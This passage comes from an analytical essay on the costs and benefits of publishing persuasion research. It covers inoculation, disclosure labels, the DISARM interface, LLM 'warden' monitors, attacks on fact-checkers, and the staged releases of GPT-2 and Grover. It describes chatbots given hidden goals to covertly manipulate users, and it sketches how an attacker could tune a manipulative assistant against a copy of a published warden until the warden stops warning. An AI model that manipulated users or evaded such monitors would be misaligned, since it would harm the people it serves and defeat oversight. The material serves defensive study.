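Writers on locks had made the same argument for openness 150 years earlier. Tomlinson (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, wrote that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". He compared publishing on locks to reporting how London's milkmen adulterated their milk, which some people feared would teach others to do it, but which he thought only taught buyers to be careful. The comparison favors openness, because a household buys milk often and can change its milkman, while the target of a fraudulent phone call may have only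 one chance to notice the deception and may not get her money back if she misses it.

### Changing habits and changing procedures

If misuse of AI exploits social habits that are hard to change, as Shevlane and Dafoe argue, it resembles the lock problem more than the software problem. Even in computer security, where machines are easy to update, getting people to choose safe passwords has proved difficult.

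During the dispute over GPT-2, some researchers suggested warning people that more of what they read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust accurate information too. This side effect has no close equivalent in software, where a good repair removes a flaw that no honest user wanted. Someone who learns to resist appeals to authority may also become less willing to believe their doctor.

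Their argument is weaker when an organisation controls the decision that the attacker wants to influence. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A company can't stop its employees from trusting a voice they recognise, but it can forbid them to transfer money until they have called back on a number they already had. One manager can impose this rule on the whole staff in a day, and it protects even employees who have never heard of artificial speech.

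No comparable rule exists for political opinions, since nobody can require a voter to call a second source before changing her mind. Defenders therefore have more options against fraud than against propaganda. Fraudsters have more to gain from a stronger strategy, as found earlier, but these options partly offset that advantage when the victim's employer or bank can insist on a check, though they don't protect a person who hands over cash at her front door.

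### When the target is a machine

Persuasion aimed at software should be easier to defend against, because an operator can change the software. Automated fact-checkers are a good test of this. They search for evidence about a claim, then use a classifier to label it true or false. Platforms could use them to check far more posts than people can.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model reword claims using the 23 SemEval techniques, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. An annotator compared 690 of the reworded claims with the evidence. The researchers then dropped eight techniques that too often made a claim impossible to verify or changed whether it was true. They tested the remaining 15 on claims from two public collections based on Wikipedia.

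On average, a technique chosen at random lowered the accuracy of each of three classifiers by about 13 percentage points, more than spelling mistakes or synonyms did. The table shows how many false claims one classifier originally caught but labeled true after rewording.

| Attacker's method | Classifier sees only the claim | Classifier also sees the correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One technique chosen at random | 31–32% | 4–7% |
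| The most damaging version of each claim | over 99% | 43–76% |

Good evidence clearly helped, and an operator can improve the evidence for all users at once. But the researchers supplied the correct evidence themselves, and they found that the rewording also made it harder for a search system to find that evidence. Evidence also made the classifier more likely to reject true claims after random rewording. It rejected 39–45% of the true claims it had previously accepted. An attacker could use this to make accurate reports look false.

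The bottom row describes an attacker who can try every version of a claim on the classifier and keep the one that works best. An operator could make this harder by limiting how many claims each user may submit. That limit would be less effective if the attacker could practise on a similar system of their own, and Leite and colleagues chose freely available models partly because attackers and operators can both obtain them. They did not test whether a claim that fools one classifier also fools another, so this practice might not help.

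Leite and colleagues defend publication because the techniques were already well documented and exposing the weakness lets others build stronger systems. They released their attack code for anyone to reuse and left defences to future work, while warning that retraining a classifier on such attacks may not fully restore its accuracy. In computer security, this would count as publishing an attack before a fix exists. They had no particular company to warn, though, because they had trained the classifiers themselves. Every operator of a real fact-checker now has to find out whether its own system has the same weakness.

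People also use persuasion to talk chatbots into breaking their rules. In these cases the developer is easy to identify, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model for every user overnight. It can't change copies that people have downloaded. The fix is also harder to define than a software patch, because a chatbot has to change its answer when a user corrects a mistake, so the developer can't simply train it to ignore arguments.

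When the target is a machine, a few engineers can read a paper on everyone's behalf. A fix is also easy to distribute if the operator still controls the system, but there may not be a complete fix.

### Whether companies can protect human targets

When the target is a person, platforms and AI developers are the nearest equivalent to a software maker. They can't change how their users think, but platforms control channels attackers use to reach people, and developers control tools attackers use to write. Changes to either can protect users who have read nothing about persuasion. For instance, a developer that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for terrorist propaganda makes that change for all its customers.

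These protections leave gaps because attackers can go elsewhere. An attacker can switch to a downloadable model after a refusal, and a fraudster removed from one platform can phone his victims instead. A landlord facing a master-key attack had to protect only his own building, but the people whom platforms try to protect use many channels, and no company is responsible for all of them.

Most persuasion strategies also have honest uses, so a platform can't remove every post that appeals to authority without also removing medical advice. It can remove fake accounts or coordinated networks, but to find them it needs to know how accounts behave, and a ranking of arguments is little help with that. Platforms therefore often can't do much with research on persuasion strategies, even when their staff read it carefully. A study of how attackers set up accounts or choose victims would be more useful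 to them.

Large platforms may also learn little from a publication because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, their own researchers may already have made the discovery. Facebook planned to spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019.

The locksmiths are a counterexample, because they had the knowledge and did not act on it. Schneier argues that software makers did the same until researchers began to publish flaws routinely. Customers could not demand repairs for flaws they had never heard of, so makers did not spend money on them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publication can raise a defender's uptake even when it doesn't change what the defender knows.

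This kind of pressure works best when a publication names a particular product. Kowal and colleagues tested chatbots and named the ones that would argue for terrorism, which gave each developer a specific fault to correct and a reason to be embarrassed. The chatbots later improved, though possibly for other reasons. A paper that describes a strategy in general terms embarrasses nobody, and each company can reasonably treat it as someone else's problem.

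Outside pressure is also necessary when the company is the source of the influence. Users of X could not have discovered from their own conversations that an instruction was slanting Grok's explanations, and the company did not need a paper to learn about an instruction it had written. In such cases, the readers who matter are journalists, regulators and competitors.

### Two catalogues that the public could read

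The Institute for Propaganda Analysis was an early attempt to protect Americans by publishing persuasion strategies. Clyde Miller, a former journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded it in 1937 with $10,000 from the department store owner Edward Filene. Schiffrin (2022) explains in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* that Miller believed propaganda had tricked him into supporting the First World War. He wanted citizens to recognise its techniques for themselves.

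The Institute published a list of seven devices, including name-calling, testimonials from admired people and the "bandwagon", which invites readers to join in because everybody else has. Its staff printed political speeches with a symbol beside each phrase to show which device the speaker was using. The SemEval list still includes name-calling and appeals to popularity.

Few people read this material directly. The Institute's monthly bulletin had 4,000 subscribers by 1938. Its most popular book analysed the speeches of Father Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose antisemitic radio broadcasts reached an estimated 30 million listeners. The book sold about 30,000 copies, one for every thousand listeners, and many of the people who bought it presumably didn't listen to Coughlin.

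Schools gave the Institute a much larger audience. It claimed that a million children were using its methods, and it corresponded with about 2,500 teachers. That would be 400 children per teacher, so either many of the children had teachers who never wrote to the Institute, or the figure is too high. But even a tenth of that figure would be more than three times the sales of the Coughlin book. Teachers brought the research on propaganda into the classroom, so the children did not have to seek it out.

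An internal memo listed advertising experts and public relations advisers among the bulletin's regular subscribers, alongside ministers, teachers and trade union leaders. These professional persuaders probably learned few new techniques from it, since the Institute took its examples from propaganda already in circulation. Schiffrin's history, which concentrates on the Institute's educational work and political troubles, does not record what they did with the bulletin.

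Newspapers hostile to the left attacked Miller, a congressional committee investigated the Institute, and its money ran out, ending the project within five years. The approach of war also changed who wanted the public to resist propaganda. In 1939 Miller wrote that analysing propaganda could not hurt a good cause. But in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war, the Institute said in its last bulletin that opponents of the government's war effort might misuse its analyses. Later that year President Roosevelt created the Office of War Information to coordinate the government's own messages, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Propaganda and the American Public*.

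The Institute's ideas spread slowly after that. Schiffrin reports that specialists in media education credit the Institute with shaping much of their current work, and that 14 American states had laws on media literacy by 2020. Attackers did not have to wait for the ideas to spread, because they were using the devices before the Institute named them.

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini also meant to protect the public when he wrote *Influence* (1984). He had trained with salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to learn how they persuaded people. He grouped their methods under six principles, such as the tendency to return favours and the appeal of things that seem scarce, and advised readers on resisting each one. The book became a standard text in marketing and sales, and Cialdini later trained businesses to use its principles ethically.

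The asymmetry of attention would predict this, since a salesperson can use the same principle hundreds of times a year. But it doesn't establish that the book did more harm than good. Sales figures can't show how many readers wanted to persuade and how many wanted to resist, and plenty of marketers use the principles honestly. Cialdini had learned the methods from professionals, so well-trained sales staff already knew them. The persuaders who gained most were probably people without such training, such as small-business owners.

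The two catalogues may have drawn different readers more because of how they were distributed than because of what they contained. The Institute supplied teachers, who could pass the material on to their classes. *Influence* reached readers mainly through bookshops, where the most likely buyers were people who expected to use it often. The two cases differ in too many other ways to prove that distribution mattered more, but a researcher who posts a dataset online and hopes the public will benefit is relying on a channel more like the bookshop.

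## Whether knowing a strategy protects the people it is aimed at

A warning that reaches millions of people is still useless if they are as easy to persuade as people who haven't heard it. Defenders can also use measures that don't require anyone to study the latest strategy. Premise 4 therefore depends on how well each defence works, what it costs, and whether it would work as well if nobody published the strategy.

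### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to disease and thought that a weakened argument could prepare people to resist it, much as a weakened germ in a vaccine does. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes two steps. People first have to realise that someone could change their minds, which gives them a reason to prepare. They then see an attack on their view together with a refutation, and so practise answering it. This protects them better than giving them more reasons for what they already believe.

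Komissarov cites research in which knowing about a cognitive bias did not reliably stop people from acting on it. A paper that describes a new strategy can therefore help with inoculation, but someone still has to write a weakened example of the strategy and a refutation, and show people both.

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the results of earlier experiments, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) puts the pooled effect at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who has had the treatment resists persuasion better than about 65% of those who haven't. This is about as large as the effect of the single openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's experiment (0.36), but one would not necessarily cancel out the other. The pooled experiments took place long before chatbots could answer a listener's objections as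 they came up.

The largest field test used advertising slots on YouTube. Researchers showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos with weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. According to Komissarov, viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have been small. Each view cost about 5 cents, so a video would pay for itself if one viewer in 10,000 avoided a $500 loss because of it. However, the researchers tested whether people could recognise manipulation, and someone can recognise it and still give in.

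It is also unclear how long the protection from a single exposure lasts, which Smith and colleagues treat as an open question. If the protection fades within months, defenders have to keep paying for new videos, while attackers can keep using the same strategy at no extra cost.

If learning to resist familiar strategies also protects people against new ones, teachers can keep using familiar examples and inoculation does not need newly published strategies. Banas and Rains found that inoculated people also resisted arguments their treatment had not covered, an effect known as umbrella protection. However, classic inoculation protects one existing opinion, and the unseen arguments attack that same opinion, so the effect may not extend to different strategies. For example, a parent who has learned to answer one argument against vaccination may cope well with a second but still be unprepared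 for a fraudster who spends a month winning her trust.

Some strategies are also hard to inoculate against. A teacher can show a class a false dilemma and explain what is wrong with it, but the most effective instruction given to chatbots in the *Science* study was to supply plenty of facts, and there is nothing wrong with that. People who learned to distrust any chatbot that offers a lot of evidence would also distrust the honest ones.

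### Lessons in how models work

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more general kind of preparation in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. One group acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word of a sentence, imitating sample answers, and choosing between pairs of replies to earn a higher score. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means it could, and one recommended hotels while favouring those marked "Featured".

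Among the 274 participants, the lessons lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, if half of the comparison group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. Participants talked to the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the result doesn't show whether they would remember it a month later.

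The lessons included some material on persuasion, such as manipulative dialogues and appeals to emotion, but none of the strategies were new.

The trained group was also less likely to give to the charity, which suggests that the lessons made people harder to persuade in general. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the fraudulent chatbot ($43.18, against $60.82), which is some evidence that they also became more discriminating. But the study had only about 46 people for each combination of lesson and chatbot, too few to establish whether the lessons increased resistance to fraud more than resistance to honest requests.

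### Labels and warnings

Advertising laws often rely on disclosure, because customers who know a recommendation is paid for can take that into account. The book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested whether this works when a chatbot makes the recommendation. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Each of the 2,012 participants used one of five versions of the shop.

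| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists them first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

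The last column is the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 12 points. Labels made people better at identifying the promoted books, but their average score was still only 35%.

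Labels may have done so little because they identified the sponsored book without revealing that the chatbot was underselling the others. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions. It also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics.

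The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, which weakens this result as evidence against labels. Those books were no worse than the rest on average, so a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to turn it down. A label might matter more for a product that people would regret buying.

At the end of the experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who wanted the book fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers explained that the chatbot had been trying to steer them. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

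### Naming the tactic during a conversation

Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed warning. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject, like managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, and it could use 17 manipulative tactics. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which displayed a warning after the third reply and marked each reply that contained a tactic. When a participant clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and what hidden purpose it might serve.

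On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief. Those with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

Nobody could offer this protection outside the laboratory yet, because DISARM took its labels from the chatbot itself, which recorded its intended tactic before each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human readers was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% is therefore an estimate of how well people would be protected by complete knowledge of an attacker's tactics and aims.

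The experiment also can't separate the effect of knowing the tactic from the effect of knowing the purpose. People who learn that an AI financial adviser is meant to get them to take dangerous risks have a good reason to ignore it, whatever tactics it uses. If knowing the purpose accounted for most of the effect, publishing strategies would do little to protect people, because a paper that describes tactics can't reveal the purpose of a particular chatbot.

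Participants seldom used what they learned to argue back. About 40% of DISARM users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. These users thought much worse of the chatbot than the other group did, but the two groups differed less in their willingness to act on its advice. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

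The experiment did not test whether DISARM would make people reject good advice, because no participant talked to an honest chatbot. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after the researchers revealed the manipulation.

### A second AI as adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) also measured the effect on honest advice. A warden is a language model that reads a person's conversation with another AI system and sends the person a private note when it detects manipulation. It can't block or change what the other system writes.

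In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business plan to present, and where to invest. Two of the four assistants were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee. Half the conditions included a warden.

The manipulative assistants brought about the intended decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the drop could have been due to chance.

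The warden did not depend on new research on persuasion. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash without special training, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it monitored. Its instructions were to look for false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, pressure that grows after a refusal, and attempts to get around normal procedures. Fraudsters have long used all of these tactics.

The manipulative assistants were ordinary models too. Their instructions gave them a goal but no unusual strategy, and did not mention a warden, so they had no reason to hide their tactics from one. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a general defence works against the tactics a model uses by default, but much less evidence about an attacker who has read a paper on a new strategy.

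It is also unclear why the warden helped. People may have followed its advice, or its presence alone may have made them more careful. Wachowiak and colleagues investigated this by simulating conversations in which another language model played the person. Manipulative assistants succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a standard warning. This suggests that explanations matter, but the simulated people mostly followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did.

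In the simulations, a stronger warden helped only slightly more than a weak one. Manipulative assistants succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated person, and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. Wardens are also cheap to run. The main simulations cost roughly $700 for 16,212 conversations, or about 4 cents each, including the assistant and the simulated person. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because a warden has to read everything its user writes.

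The main drawback of wardens is that they sometimes warn people about honest assistants. In the experiment with real people, participants with honest assistants made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the hiring scenario, for instance, the warden flagged a balanced discussion of two candidates as an attempt to steer the user.

Whether this cost is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. A warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, it does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative:

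0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.086 × 0.80

Most people's conversations with AI systems are probably less dangerous than that. If a bad decision does ten times as much damage as spoiling a good one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for a call about a bank transfer than for a chat about recipes. The calculation also counts some harmless changes as mistakes. In the file scenario, people with a warden often offered the honest assistant a single file instead of a whole folder, which was arguably wiser.

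### Limiting a model to accurate claims

Defenders can also try to limit what an AI system will write, so that protecting its users doesn't depend on their recognising a strategy. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues included a simple version of such a limit. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it.

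With no restriction on its arguments, the model was about equally persuasive in both directions. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one, and the drop from 12.9 was small enough to be due to chance.

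Unlike wardens and lessons, the accuracy instruction weakened misleading persuasion without measurably weakening honest persuasion. It also required no knowledge of persuasion strategies. Many strategies involve falsehoods, so limiting falsehoods can weaken a strategy that nobody has described.

Part of the improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate information it had begun to present counted against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory and still had 64% of its usual effect.

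A model can mislead people using only true statements. For example, it can mention that a government once lied about a secret programme, leave out everything that makes the present case different, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It is hard to counter because a fact-checker who examines each statement separately will find nothing false.

The instruction also does not stop attackers who write their own. To work against them, the limit has to be built into the model. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, came close to having such a limit. Even with explicit permission to invent evidence, it argued for the conspiracy theory in only about a fifth of conversations, and its users' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction to argue for the theory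 in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An attacker could choose one of those models, or a downloadable one with its safeguards removed.

Defenders can also repair some of the damage afterwards. The researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and had it rebut its own false claims. With GPT-4o, this left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. The rebuttals addressed specific claims, so they required no knowledge of a strategy. But they came immediately and from a source that had the full conversation. Victims of a real attack would seldom get such a correction.

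### Detection software

A platform can also protect people who never see a warning by using detectors to flag manipulative posts. Detailed descriptions of a strategy might help detectors more than they help people, who can get bored or forget them. The detectors in BRIES, Volkova and colleagues' system, are language models that are given a list of the 23 SemEval techniques and identify which ones a text contains. The researchers tried adding a description of each technique to the list.

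Giving the models descriptions of the techniques helped in some cases and hurt in others. The F1 score of Llama 3 8B, a small model, rose from 0.11 to 0.70 for whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of something similar). But the score of Gemma 2 27B for false dilemmas fell from 1.00 to 0.53, and GPT-4 did slightly better without descriptions. Models that already know a technique well may gain nothing from a description of it. A new strategy would be a better test because no model could have learned about it in training, but BRIES used only well-known techniques.

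Examples may help more than descriptions, as the gain from training on *MisSynth*'s synthetic fallacies suggests, though those were familiar types of fallacy too.

Another part of BRIES rewrites a text to make it harder to attack. Volkova and colleagues call this inoculation, but unlike McGuire's method, it treats the text rather than the reader. They judged the rewritten texts with software that scores features such as emotion and moral language, so there is no evidence yet that the rewriting protects readers.

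### When attackers adapt

All these results come from attackers who were not trying to get around the defence. A published detector makes that easy, because attackers can test their drafts on it and discard any it catches. Suppose each draft independently has a 90% chance of being caught. An attacker with 22 drafts, which a language model can write in minutes, then has about a 90% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90).

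In 2019, the Grover fake-news detector did worse when an attacker selected the generated articles most likely to evade it. It recovered only after training on articles selected this way, so defenders need examples of what is getting past them. Leite and colleagues' more recent attack on automated fact-checkers also did far more damage when the attacker could select the best wording of each claim.

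A defence that attackers can evade is still useful if evading it makes them less persuasive. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the covert chatbot was harder to notice than the openly promotional one, but it also sold fewer sponsored books. Its advantage over the search engine was 18.3 percentage points, compared with 38.8 for the openly promotional chatbot. To stay unnoticed, it had cut back on several tactics, including flat descriptions of the unsponsored books.

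That result concerns hiding a strategy from customers, but attackers may lose less persuasiveness by hiding it from software. A detector looks for particular techniques, and Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion may not depend on them. If that is generally true, an attacker can remove the cues a detector recognises and still be almost as persuasive.

Wardens probably have a similar weakness. Wachowiak and colleagues published their warden's instructions, which include staying silent when its concerns are speculative. An attacker could use them to build a copy of the warden, then adjust a manipulative assistant until the copy gave no warnings. Nobody has yet measured how much influence the assistant would keep after those adjustments.

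### What a new strategy adds for defenders

If general defences also work against new strategies, defenders gain little from reading about each one, but attackers gain less too. In the invented example used to explain the formula, publication let attackers add 6 units of harm and let defenders avert 5. If everyone had a warden that cut a new strategy's success to a little under half of what it would otherwise be, as it did for ordinary manipulation in the experiment, the harm added would fall to about 2.8 units. The harm averted would fall to about 2.3, because there would be less harm to avert. Publication would still do more harm than good, but by half a unit instead of one.

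Publishing a strategy has a larger benefit when the general defences miss it. They could miss a chatbot that disparages the alternatives by giving every rival product faint praise. The chatbot doesn't invent a deadline, impersonate anyone or pressure the customer, so the warden's list of warning signs doesn't clearly cover what it does. If the warden misses this tactic, the warden's developer could add a sentence to its instructions and protect every user with the next update.

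In that case, the defenders' uptake depends on how many people use a warden whose developer reads the research, rather than on how many read it themselves. If this raised uptake from 0.05 to 0.30 in the invented example, the harm averted would rise from 5 units to 30, well above the 6 that attackers add. Wardens would then work somewhat like automatic software updates, which make it worthwhile to disclose software flaws. But the added sentence might not work, as the mixed results from BRIES suggest, and it might produce more false warnings about honest assistants. The developer would have to test it on conversations with both manipulative and honest assistants.

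Auditors and regulators can also use specific knowledge that would be little help to a customer. A customer sees one conversation and can't easily tell a flat description from an honest one. An auditor who knows about this tactic can run hundreds of conversations and check whether a chatbot consistently writes less about products nobody has paid to promote. An auditor who knows about paltering can check whether a model's true statements lead to a false conclusion.

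The argument that defenders need new strategies is weakest for individual targets. DISARM and the warden gave people an explanation when they needed it, but someone who read about a strategy months ago has to remember and recognise it without help while the attacker tries to distract them. Inoculation is meant to make this possible, but the evidence that it works comes from familiar techniques.

Defenders most need to know about the strategies that existing defences miss, and attackers would value those strategies most for the same reason. But the developers and auditors who can act on this knowledge are few enough for a researcher to contact directly, unlike the general public.

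## Publishing only part of the work

A research team can publish its findings but withhold its prompt, delay publication by six months, or share its data only with people it has vetted. Each choice changes how many attackers and defenders can use the work, usually by different amounts. A team can therefore make publication safer by withholding whatever attackers need more than defenders do.

### What each kind of content gives to whom

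Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between attackers who benefit from findings and those who benefit from code. They also point out that a trained model matters most to attackers who can't afford to train one. The table extends this reasoning to the five kinds of content in persuasion research.

| Content | Attackers it helps most | Defenders it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| General finding | Propaganda firms able to turn it into a method | Regulators, and AI developers deciding what to test |
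| Strategy described in words | Propaganda firms, and fraudsters if it is simple | Teachers, auditors and developers of wardens |
| Prompt | Lone fraudsters and small campaigns | Teams that want to repeat the experiment |
| Finished messages | Anyone training a persuasive model | Makers of detection software |
| Trained model | Groups with technical staff but little money | Researchers studying how the model persuades |

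It is hard to withhold a paper's general finding, because without it the paper has nothing to report. Most defenders also need that finding. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots can change how people invest doesn't need the prompt used in the study.

Publishing a description of a persuasion strategy helps defenders when one defender, such as the developer of a warden, can use it to protect many people. Otherwise, it mainly helps attackers.

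Prompts are the easiest part to withhold. A teacher or a bank's fraud team seldom needs the exact wording, but a fraudster with no interest in research can paste a prompt into a chatbot.

A team that releases finished messages can label the technique each one uses but withhold the scores showing how far each one changed readers' minds. The technique labels give developers of detection software most of what they need, and the scores would be more useful than the labels to someone training a persuasive model.

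Of the five, a trained model that writes persuasive replies would help attackers the most relative to defenders. It would save an attacker the roughly £100,000 in participant fees that the recipe in the *Science* study requires, and few defenders would have any use for it. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

When the effects of publishing are uncertain, a team has a reason to start with the safest parts, because it can release more later but can't take back what it has published.

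### Delay, vetted access and defences

Staged release means publishing a system in steps and using the time between them to study risks and watch for misuse. It works only if the withheld part stays secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the model itself leaked 12 days later.

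Delay also does little to reduce harm unless defenders prepare in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strategy works for 24 months before newer AI models make it obsolete. It causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders adapt, which takes six months, and 2 units a month afterwards. If the team publishes at once, the total harm is 6 × 10 + 18 × 2 = 96 units.

Now suppose the team tells defenders privately and publishes six months later, with a 20% chance that attackers find the strategy at the start of the wait. The expected harm is 0.2 × 60 + 18 × 2 = 48 units, half as much as with immediate publication. But if the team tells nobody and defenders start work only on publication, the expected harm is 0.2 × 60 + 6 × 10 + 12 × 2 = 96 units, the same as with immediate publication.

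Restricted access lets selected outsiders study the sensitive part while keeping it from everyone else. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. If a company chooses its own auditors, they may fear losing access after an unflattering report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose them instead. The board could also admit researchers the company would not think to invite.

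A team can also release a defence together with the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and advice, then publishing those more freely than the rest. This takes time, and it works only if a defence exists.

### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI tried several of these options in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It made four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

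*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account. The company hoped to learn from each release about the risks of the next, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. It also gave four research organisations early access, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface that let them generate text without holding the model. These agreements took extensive negotiation.

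The partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained it on four collections of extremist writing, and it soon produced text that fitted each ideology. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge fake news articles. About 66% found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which did about as well as real *New York Times* articles. A propagandist willing to select the best output could therefore get most of the full model's credibility from the version released in May, and nearly all of it from the one released in August.

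Researchers at the University of Washington faced the same decision with Grover, a model designed to write fake news. They published the code and data, gave the larger versions of the model to other researchers who asked by email, and made everything public several months later. They argued that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to study one, and that secrecy was no protection.

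Critics also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Those researchers wait so that the flaw can be fixed, but nobody was preparing a similar fix to protect readers from fake news, so OpenAI had no obvious date to end its delay.

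The Brown students published their copy before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Withholding his replica gave little protection once the Brown copy was public. Solaiman and colleagues concede that OpenAI could no longer keep the model secret, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions, and a determined attacker could reproduce the rest.

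Both sides wanted better detectors. Grover's makers argued that a model which writes fake news is also the best tool for recognising it, which would be a strong reason to release one. But in OpenAI's experiments, a detector built from RoBERTa, a language model poorly suited to writing, did better than one of similar capacity built from GPT-2. The RoBERTa detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy.

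Defenders did need samples of the text, and samples from small models were not enough, because detectors trained on them did worse on the writing of larger models. Detectors trained on large models' writing did well on both. In May OpenAI published samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding. This let detector makers train on the most advanced text available, while giving attackers only miscellaneous writing.

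OpenAI released its detector in November along with the full model, but acknowledged that attackers could use the detector to practise evasion. Even with high accuracy, the detector could flag more human posts than machine-written ones if few posts were machine-written. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2 and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of text, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones.

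OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, mainly after the press coverage in February, but they seemed to lack the skill to do much, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November it had found no direct misuse on public forums. It warned that governments and skilled criminals were much harder to observe, and that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled attackers use such models.

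Such interfaces now exist, and the influence operations that OpenAI has reported since 2024 used ChatGPT. The lack of detected misuse in 2019 therefore doesn't show that staged release prevented any. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI may have missed the misuse. The Brown replica favours the first explanation, since withholding the official version could no longer stop anyone who knew about the copy.

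### Persuading models out of their safety training

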